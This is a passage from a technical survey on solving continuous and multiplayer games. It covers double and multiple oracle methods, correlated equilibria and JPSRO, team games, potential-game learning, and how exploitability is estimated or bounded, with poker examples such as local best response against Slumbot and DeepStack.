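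The hardness results for sparse games concern errors that shrink as the game grows. A fixed error is easier to achieve if it is large enough. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with an error of about 0.31 for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under a widely used assumption about PPAD, achieving some smaller constant error takes at least roughly n^(log n) time, where n is the size of the game. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) extends this kind of bound to every fixed error below 1 by using more players. For two players, the result of Lipton and colleagues on small supports gives an algorithm that tries every pair of supports of logarithmic size and takes about this long. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂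 n) is about 10³⁰.

So recoding a continuous general-sum game as a finite one may only move the difficulty to the last step. These are worst-case results about large games, and existing solvers often handle games with ten or twenty strategies per player. Keeping the finite game small therefore matters more than in the zero-sum case, where linear programming can handle thousands of strategies.

### Double oracle for any number of players

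Like double oracle, the multiple oracle algorithm of Kroupa and Votroubek keeps the finite game small, adding only a best response for each player at every step. Without a single game value, there are no upper and lower bounds to compare, so the algorithm stops when no player's best response improves that player's current payoff by more than ε.

Double oracle's guarantees extend to every continuous game. If the stopping tolerance ε is above 0, the algorithm stops after finitely many steps. If ε is 0, the limit of any convergent subsequence of its solutions is an equilibrium. These equilibria may give the players different payoffs in a general-sum game, whereas in a zero-sum game they all have the same value.

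Kroupa and Votroubek measure convergence in Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one mixed strategy into another. If the target is a single action y, the distance is

Σ p(x) |x − y|,

summed over the actions x that the player mixes. Double oracle's run on the running example shows why this is a sensible choice. The exact equilibrium has player 1 choosing 0.2. At the fourth step player 1 mixed 0 and 0.375, at a distance of 0.187, and at the fifth 0.1875 and 0.375, at a distance of 0.023. Total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of exact sets of actions, stays at its maximum of 1 because neither mixture contains 0.2.

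The proof assumes that a solver returns an exact equilibrium of every restricted game and that the oracles find globally best responses. Kroupa and Votroubek used linear programming for zero-sum games and the PATH solver for a two-player general-sum game. For larger general-sum games they used the Gambit library, whose solvers occasionally returned nothing or looped forever. When one failed, they switched to another.

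On the general-sum polynomial game of Stein and colleagues, the algorithm found nearly the same equilibrium they had reported, in at most 0.2 seconds on a laptop. It also solved a three-player game in which every pair of players has a polynomial payoff and all payoffs add up to zero. In the solution, one player mixes 1 and −1, and another mixes 0.35 and 0.36, which probably approximate a single number between them.

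Games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player games, and all the players' payoffs add up to zero, are an exception to the hardness results because linear programming solves them when they are finite. In 100 random five-player games of this kind, the algorithm reached an error of 0.01 after about five iterations and 0.78 seconds on average. A test on finite versions gave weaker evidence of small supports, because the algorithm needed 17.7 iterations on average when each player had only 20 strategies.

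The number of players had little effect on running time in random general-sum games with polynomial payoffs. Kroupa and Votroubek attribute this to small equilibrium supports, and say the field needs harder test games to judge how well the method scales.

### A shared random signal

Players can avoid both the selection problem and the hardness of computing Nash equilibria by coordinating their randomness. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing and each can go or wait. A driver who goes alone earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and each driver loses 10 if they crash. In two equilibria, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In a third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both wait in 100 of 121 cases and they crash in one. Each driver then earns 0 on average.

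A traffic light does better. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part. No player can gain by disobeying, whatever the recommendation. Let a be the probability that both drivers go, b that only driver 1 goes, c that only driver 2 goes, and d that both wait. When the light tells driver 1 to go, waiting instead saves 10 if the other driver is also going and gives up 1 if not, so obeying requires 10a ≤ b. The full list of conditions is

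- 10a ≤ b and d ≤ 10c for driver 1,
- 10a ≤ c and d ≤ 10b for driver 2.

The probabilities must also be nonnegative and add up to 1. Letting a fair coin decide who goes (b = c = 1/2) meets all the conditions and gives each driver an expected payoff of 0.5. The Nash equilibria are exactly the solutions in which the players' actions are independent.

A coarse correlated equilibrium asks less. Each player has to decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation, so the only deviation is to commit to a fixed action a′. If σ(s) is the probability of joint action s, and s₋ᵢ is what the others do in it, the condition for player i is

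Σ σ(s) [uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0 for every a′.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each player has two actions, but not in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the mediator picks a move at random and gives it to both players. Every game is a tie, and a player who commits to paper in advance also averages zero, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has rock too and can win with paper.

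Both definitions suit a finite population of policies because their conditions are linear in σ. A linear program can find an equilibrium from the payoff table and can also maximise a goal such as the players' total payoff. For three players with 100 policies each, the program has a million variables, with 29,700 deviation constraints for correlated equilibria and 300 for coarse ones. The number of variables grows exponentially with the number of players. Assos and colleagues' algorithm for infinite games is also designed to find coarse correlated equilibria when there are more than two players.

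In a sequential game, the table of all full plans is usually too large to write down. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding an exact correlated equilibrium over full plans is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game. For a game tree with N end points, their method returns a mixture of at most 1 + N(N − 1) joint plans, which is 9,901 when N is 100. The problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the number of joint plans must stay within a similar limit, but an efficient algorithm may still exist without that limit.

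### Populations with a joint meta-strategy

Marris and colleagues proposed Joint PSRO (JPSRO), which replaces PSRO's separate meta-strategies with one distribution over combinations of policies. In the coarse version, each player trains one new policy against the other players' part of this distribution. In the other version, a player trains a response to each policy the mediator might recommend, because the player can infer something different from each recommendation about what the others will do. A player with ten policies in use may therefore need ten training runs per round instead of one.

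Marris and colleagues prove that the first version converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game and the second to a correlated equilibrium. The proof assumes exact best responses and relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, so convergence takes exponential time in the worst case.

The players still need to agree on which distribution to use. Maximising total payoff doesn't identify a single distribution in the traffic game, because the total is 1 whether the drivers use a fair coin or driver 1 always goes. Marris and colleagues suggest the correlated equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. It is always unique, and a quadratic program can find it. In the traffic game it has a ≈ 0.033, b = c ≈ 0.327 and d ≈ 0.313. The drivers crash in about 3% of cases and earn 0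 on average, no more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A stricter variant, which maximises the advantage of obeying over disobeying, selects the fair coin.

Marris and colleagues tested the coarse version of JPSRO with exact best responses and payoffs. In three-player Kuhn poker, it converged to a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy with several ways of choosing the distribution. In Trade Comm, two players with the same payoff have to find compatible trades. Every exact coarse correlated solver reached the best possible payoff, but the usual PSRO solvers did not. JPSRO also found the best achievable total payoff in Sheriff, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an inspector. These games are small, and Marris and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work. Bighashdel and colleagues note in their paper on sharing experience between players that NeuPL's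 designers have since combined NeuPL with JPSRO.

A joint meta-strategy also needs a shared signal when the policies are used. If the drivers lose the traffic light and each tosses a private fair coin, they crash a quarter of the time and their average payoff falls from 0.5 to −2.25.

### Treating a team as one player

In football or bridge, two teams have opposite interests and the members of each team share a payoff. If teammates randomise independently, finding a Nash equilibrium in such a game is as hard as in general-sum games, despite the resemblance to a two-player zero-sum game. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete with two players on each side. This hardness helps to explain why some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in these games.

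Teammates who can share a random draw before play avoid this problem. Suppose two teammates each show a coin while an opponent names a side, and the team wins if both coins show the other side. With independent tosses, the team can guarantee a win only 1/4 of the time. With one shared toss that sets both coins, it can guarantee a win 1/2 of the time. The team then acts as a single player choosing among joint plans, so the game again has a value, interchangeable equilibrium strategies and a linear program for computing them. The resulting equilibrium, in which teammates cannot communicate during play, is called a "team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device" (TMECor).

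*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) applies PSRO to this two-player game. In each round, cooperative reinforcement learning trains all members of a team together against the other team's meta-strategy. Training can use every member's observations, but each member sees only their own during play. Finding the best joint response is intractable in general, so convergence is guaranteed only if training comes close to that response.

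A second version, Mix-and-Match, lets a policy from one round play alongside a teammate's policy from another. After ten rounds, a team of two has 100 joint strategies instead of ten, and the payoff table has 10,000 entries instead of 100. McAleer and colleagues expect the larger table to be worthwhile because evaluating policies usually takes less computation than training new ones. In their experiments, Mix-and-Match outperformed the basic version. The basic approach reached equilibrium in few rounds in small team versions of Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, where joint responses were computed exactly. In the far larger Google Research Football, both versions used learned responses and beat ordinary self-play, though wins against self-play don't measure exploitability.

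Later work focuses on the team's joint response. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trains teammates one after another, so that each update improves the team's payoff. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) proposes H-PSRO, for teams whose members have different roles. According to its project page, H-PSRO won 59%, 85% and 100% of matches against three standard cooperative learning methods, while Team-PSRO won 20%, 10% and 95%.

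### Shared incentives and the quality of the result

Learning is easier when the players' incentives are aligned, as in a potential game. In such a game, whenever one player alone changes their action, their payoff changes by exactly as much as a shared function φ of all the players' actions. Every change that benefits the player making it therefore raises φ, so players who take turns improving their payoffs can't cycle as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Engineers sometimes design the payoffs of separate controllers to form a potential game, with φ equal to the performance of the whole system.

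Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie, in *Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets*, give a learning algorithm for potential games in which each player chooses a number from an interval. Each player keeps an estimate Q(x) of what action x earns against the others, and a mixed strategy stored as a list of weighted points. In every round,

- the players draw actions from their mixed strategies, and each moves Q a fraction γ of the way towards what every action would have earned in that round,
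- each player draws a new point from a density proportional to e^(Q(x)/η), gives it weight α, and scales the old weights down by 1 − α.

Both fractions shrink over time, and α shrinks faster, so the estimates keep up with the strategies. The players don't need to see one another's actions, but they need to know what each of their own alternatives would have earned. In a traffic network, for example, a driver could work this out from how busy the roads were.

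Perkins and colleagues prove that the mixed strategies converge with probability 1 to a connected set of logit equilibria if payoffs are Lipschitz and such sets are isolated from each other. In a logit equilibrium, every player uses the smoothed best response above. The smoothed dynamics behind the algorithm increase the average of φ plus η times the players' entropy until they reach a logit equilibrium. For small η, the strategies put most of their probability near a critical point of φ, which need not be its maximum.

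Suppose two players choose numbers from −1 to 1 and both receive

xy + 0.2(x + y).

Both players choosing 1 is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1.4. Both choosing −1 is another, with a payoff of 0.6, and both choosing −0.2 is a third, with a payoff of −0.04. All three have zero exploitability. With η = 0.1, the dynamics can settle with both players' averages near 0.91, where the expected payoff is about 1.19, or with both near −0.85, where it is about 0.38. If both averages start at −0.5, the dynamics lead to the worse outcome unless sampling noise carries the players away from it.

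Methods that add best responses can miss the better equilibrium too. If the multiple oracle algorithm or JPSRO starts with −1 as each player's only action, the best response to −1 is −1, so the algorithm stops immediately at an exact equilibrium with a payoff of 0.6. Each player would gain 0.8 if both switched to 1, but a player who switched alone would get a payoff of −1. A joint best response, like those Team-PSRO trains, would make this switch because it changes both players' actions at once.

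## How can one check that the finite solution holds in the full game?

Suppose that in the running example, with payoff 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, each player may use only the action 0. The restricted game then has a single outcome, so any solver finds its exact solution, and exploitability within the restricted game is zero. But in the full game, player 2 gains 1 by switching to y = 1.

A check inside the restricted game therefore shows only that the solver worked. The false equilibrium of the truncated price competition would have passed this check. To test a solution in the original game, we have to fix both strategies and search the original strategy sets for better replies. We need to search only pure strategies, but we must find the best one in the entire set.

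### What a trained opponent can show

In a large game, the searcher is usually a program that trains against the fixed strategies. If it finds the replies p̂ and q̂ to the pair (p, q) in a zero-sum game, the estimated exploitability is

U(p̂, q) − U(p, q̂).

The gain that the responders achieve against the finite solution is a lower bound on its exploitability, because no reply earns more than a best response. A low figure can mean either that the strategies are good or that the responders are weak.

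In the running example, gradient play can end near x = 0.24 and y = 0.21, where exploitability is 0.70. A gradient search for a better y that starts just below 0.21 moves to −1 and finds the full gain of 0.70, but one that starts just above moves to 1 and finds only 0.30. If the search starts exactly where the slope is zero, it doesn't move and so finds no gain.

The negative estimates for Sequential Blotto in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* came from responders trained with PPO. An estimate is negative when the two responders together earn less than the strategies they replace. Copying the current strategies would give zero, so a clearly negative estimate means that the responders trained badly, and reporting it as zero would hide that. The estimates also took up to 12 hours, for strategies that had trained in less than four.

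Sampling noise can instead make the estimated gain too high. If we test 100 replies that gain nothing, each with a standard error of 0.05, the best result will show a gain of about 0.125 on average. To get a valid lower bound on the largest possible gain, we have to test the chosen reply again in fresh games.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained responders that combine reinforcement learning with search and can look up the opponent's action probabilities. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the exact exploitability is 4.74. A responder that stored a table of situations found 4.72, and one with a neural network found 4.07. The exact calculation took 30 microseconds and their method took 150 seconds, so it makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible.

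In chess, their responder learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 training updates but failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the responder never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the responder beat a program that had won every game against two established Go programs. It steered the game to a position that the program wrongly judged as won under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win.

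### When an upper bound is available

An upper bound requires a guarantee that no better response exists. In a small finite game, a program can compute exact best responses by going through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this computation as barely feasible for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points; no-limit hold'em is far larger.

In a continuous game, we can combine a dense search with a limit on how fast the payoff changes. The steepest slopes in the running example are 11 in x and 10 in y. If we try every multiple of 0.001 from −1 to 1 for each player, no action is more than 0.0005 from one we tried. The search can therefore underestimate the players' combined gain by at most

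11 × 0.0005 + 10 × 0.0005 = 0.0105.

For the pair x = 0.2 and y = 0.21, the search finds an exploitability of 0.386 and proves that the true value is at most about 0.396. The curvature bound for grids reduces the possible error to 0.000001, because the second derivatives are at most 4 and the search includes both endpoints of the interval.

This takes about 4,000 payoff evaluations, but with six coordinates per action, the same spacing would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ points per player.

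A search for a profitable deviation can often skip large regions of the strategy space. Against player 2's equilibrium mixture, player 1 earns −0.48 by choosing x = 0.2 and about −2.79 by choosing x = −0.875. The payoff's slope is at most 11, so the payoff can reach at most about −1.42 anywhere between −1 and −0.75. This is below −0.48, so one evaluation rules out the whole interval. In a polynomial game where each player chooses a single number, Parrilo's sum-of-squares method guarantees, without a search, that no deviation is profitable.

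Some theorems extend a check on a restricted set of strategies to the full game. Kubíček and colleagues prove one for games whose payoff is concave for player 1 and convex for player 2. Their bound on the effect of Gaussian noise, (M₁ + M₂)σ²/2, also limits how much exploitability rises when players may use all strategies instead of only Gaussians with standard deviation σ. If the bound is 0.02, a pair of strategies with an exploitability of 0.03 among such Gaussians has an exploitability of at most 0.05 in the full game. The 0.03 must be exact or an upper bound, so an estimate from a trained responder is not enough.

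### Lowering the estimate during training

Exploitability can also serve as a training target, but lowering it by gradient descent would require new best responses at every step. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) instead trains strategies and responses together, the strategies to lower the estimated exploitability and the responses to raise it.

One stored response per player is not enough. In the game xy, player 1's best response is 1 when y is positive and −1 when y is negative. Whenever y changes sign, a single stored response has to move from one end of the interval to the other. While it moves, player 2 adapts to an outdated response, and the two players can keep cycling.

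One version of ApproxED trains a network to map the players' current strategies to a response for each player. The other stores an ensemble of ten candidate responses per player and uses the one that currently has the highest payoff. In the game xy, if each ensemble contains −1 and 1, the exploitability estimate is exactly |x| + |y|, and lowering it leads to the equilibrium without circling. The method weights the candidates' updates by rank, as SISAMS does with actions.

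Martin and Sandholm compared both versions with other gradient methods over 64 runs per experiment. ApproxED converged fastest on xy, on the Glicksberg–Gross game and in Kuhn poker with two and three players. In three-player matching pennies, it converged while the other methods diverged. It also did best in a security game, where an attacker chooses a point in a square and a defender tries to place one or two guards near it.

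These games are small, and Martin and Sandholm left studying the effect of the ensemble's size to later work. The response network is also hard to scale up, because if a player's policy has a million weights, the network needs a million inputs for that policy and a million outputs for the response to it.

A more basic difficulty is that the method lowers only a lower bound on exploitability, so the true exploitability can be high even when the estimate is low. Suppose that in the running example, player 1's candidates cover the interval well, but all of player 2's start close to 1 and settle at 1, as the points of a particle method can. Training then leads player 1 to 0.75, the best choice against 1, and player 2 to 0.21, the single action that is hardest to exploit. The estimate is −0.22, but the true exploitability is 5.28, because player 2 could switch to −1. A final check therefore needs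 responders that were not used in training and that start from many different places.

### A one-step opponent for poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR) for no-limit hold'em. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program, but can look up how the program would act with any cards. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each action. To choose an action, it assumes that the program may fold immediately, and that otherwise both players check or call until the end of the hand.

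Let P be the pot, f the probability that the program folds to a bet of b, and w the probability of beating the hands that don't fold. If LBR has nothing to call, it values the bet at

fP + (1 − f)[w(P + b) − (1 − w)b].

For example, if P = b = 10, f = 0.4 and w = 0.45, the bet is worth 6.1. If LBR would win 55% of the time by checking, checking is worth 5.5, so LBR bets.

LBR plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the best possible opponent would. How much it wins depends strongly on its settings. Against the 2016 version of Slumbot, LBR won 4,020 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it checked or called in the first two rounds and then chose among folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, it bet too much too early and won only 763, close to the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

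Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that had solved a game with only those four options, without simplifying the cards. In that restricted game, an exact best response won 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program, while LBR lost 536 and so missed the weakness. When LBR could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The program's exploitability in the full game was therefore more than 25 times its exploitability in the restricted game.

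Timbers and colleagues compared LBR with their learned responder on three simple hold'em strategies. The figures are in big blinds, added over both seats.

| Strategy | Exact exploitability | Learned responder | LBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random actions | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

LBR does well against a player who always calls because it assumes exactly that. Exploiting random play requires planning several actions ahead, which LBR doesn't do.

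A loss for LBR is therefore hard to interpret. LBR lost more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the program in Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), *DeepStack*. They concluded that either DeepStack is much harder to exploit than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses requires looking further ahead.

### The Gaussian mixture agent against Slumbot

Kubíček and colleagues evaluated their hold'em agent, which learned its bet sizes during training, with LBR and matches against Slumbot. It won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot over 900,000 hands. That range runs from a loss of 23 to a win of 50, so the result doesn't show which program is stronger. Halving the range would take 3.6 million hands.

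A variance reduction method called AIVAT subtracts an estimate of luck from each result without changing the average. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands, while *PokerSkill* (2026) reports about a thirtieth. *PokerSkill* also says that GTO Wizard's benchmark is the only public one for this game that offers AIVAT.

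Even if a match result were exact, it would not measure exploitability, as with Littman's soccer policies. In the running example, if player 2 always plays 1 against the equilibrium action 0.2, it appears to play perfectly, but player 1 could gain about 0.6 by switching to 0.75. A fixed equilibrium opponent doesn't punish such errors, which Provost and colleagues call frequency mistakes because the player uses good actions in the wrong proportions.

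Slumbot is not an equilibrium player either. Provost and colleagues report that their program beat it by 194 ± 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. Playing as well as Slumbot is evidence of practical strength, but a program that does so could still lose heavily to other opponents.

Matches against an agent's own earlier versions can mislead too. In early runs, Kubíček and colleagues found that newer versions kept improving against older ones while doing substantially worse against Slumbot. The agent had stopped exploring some bets, and its play after those bets had deteriorated.

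Match results and exploitability may also rank methods differently. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) compared ways of training further during play. In small games with weak starting strategies, a method based on safe subgame solving reduced exploitability most. In larger games, where the methods could only be compared by playing matches, an unsafe method often scored higher.

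The Gaussian mixture agent's LBR value was −1,622.7 ± 158.9, but the paper doesn't state whose winnings this measures. In Lisý and Bowling's tables, positive numbers are wins for LBR. By that convention, LBR would have lost, and the result would be almost no evidence of how exploitable the agent is. But Kubíček and colleagues plot the value as the agent's head-to-head performance, next to its results against Slumbot, which suggests the agent lost. The size of the number supports this reading, since LBR lost far less to DeepStack.

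If the agent did lose, a perfect opponent could win at least about 1.46 big blinds per hand from it, nearly twice what a player who always folds would lose. The agent would be far from equilibrium despite its result against Slumbot. LBR won less from it than from the 2016 Slumbot with the same settings, but this doesn't prove that the agent is less exploitable, because both figures are lower bounds on exploitability.

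LBR could bet only the pot or all-in against an agent that had learned to handle many bet sizes, so other sizes might reveal more weaknesses. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, supplements LBR with an opponent trained by reinforcement learning against the program being tested. Such an opponent could plan several actions ahead, and if it could bet any amount, it could also search for sizes that the program handles badly.
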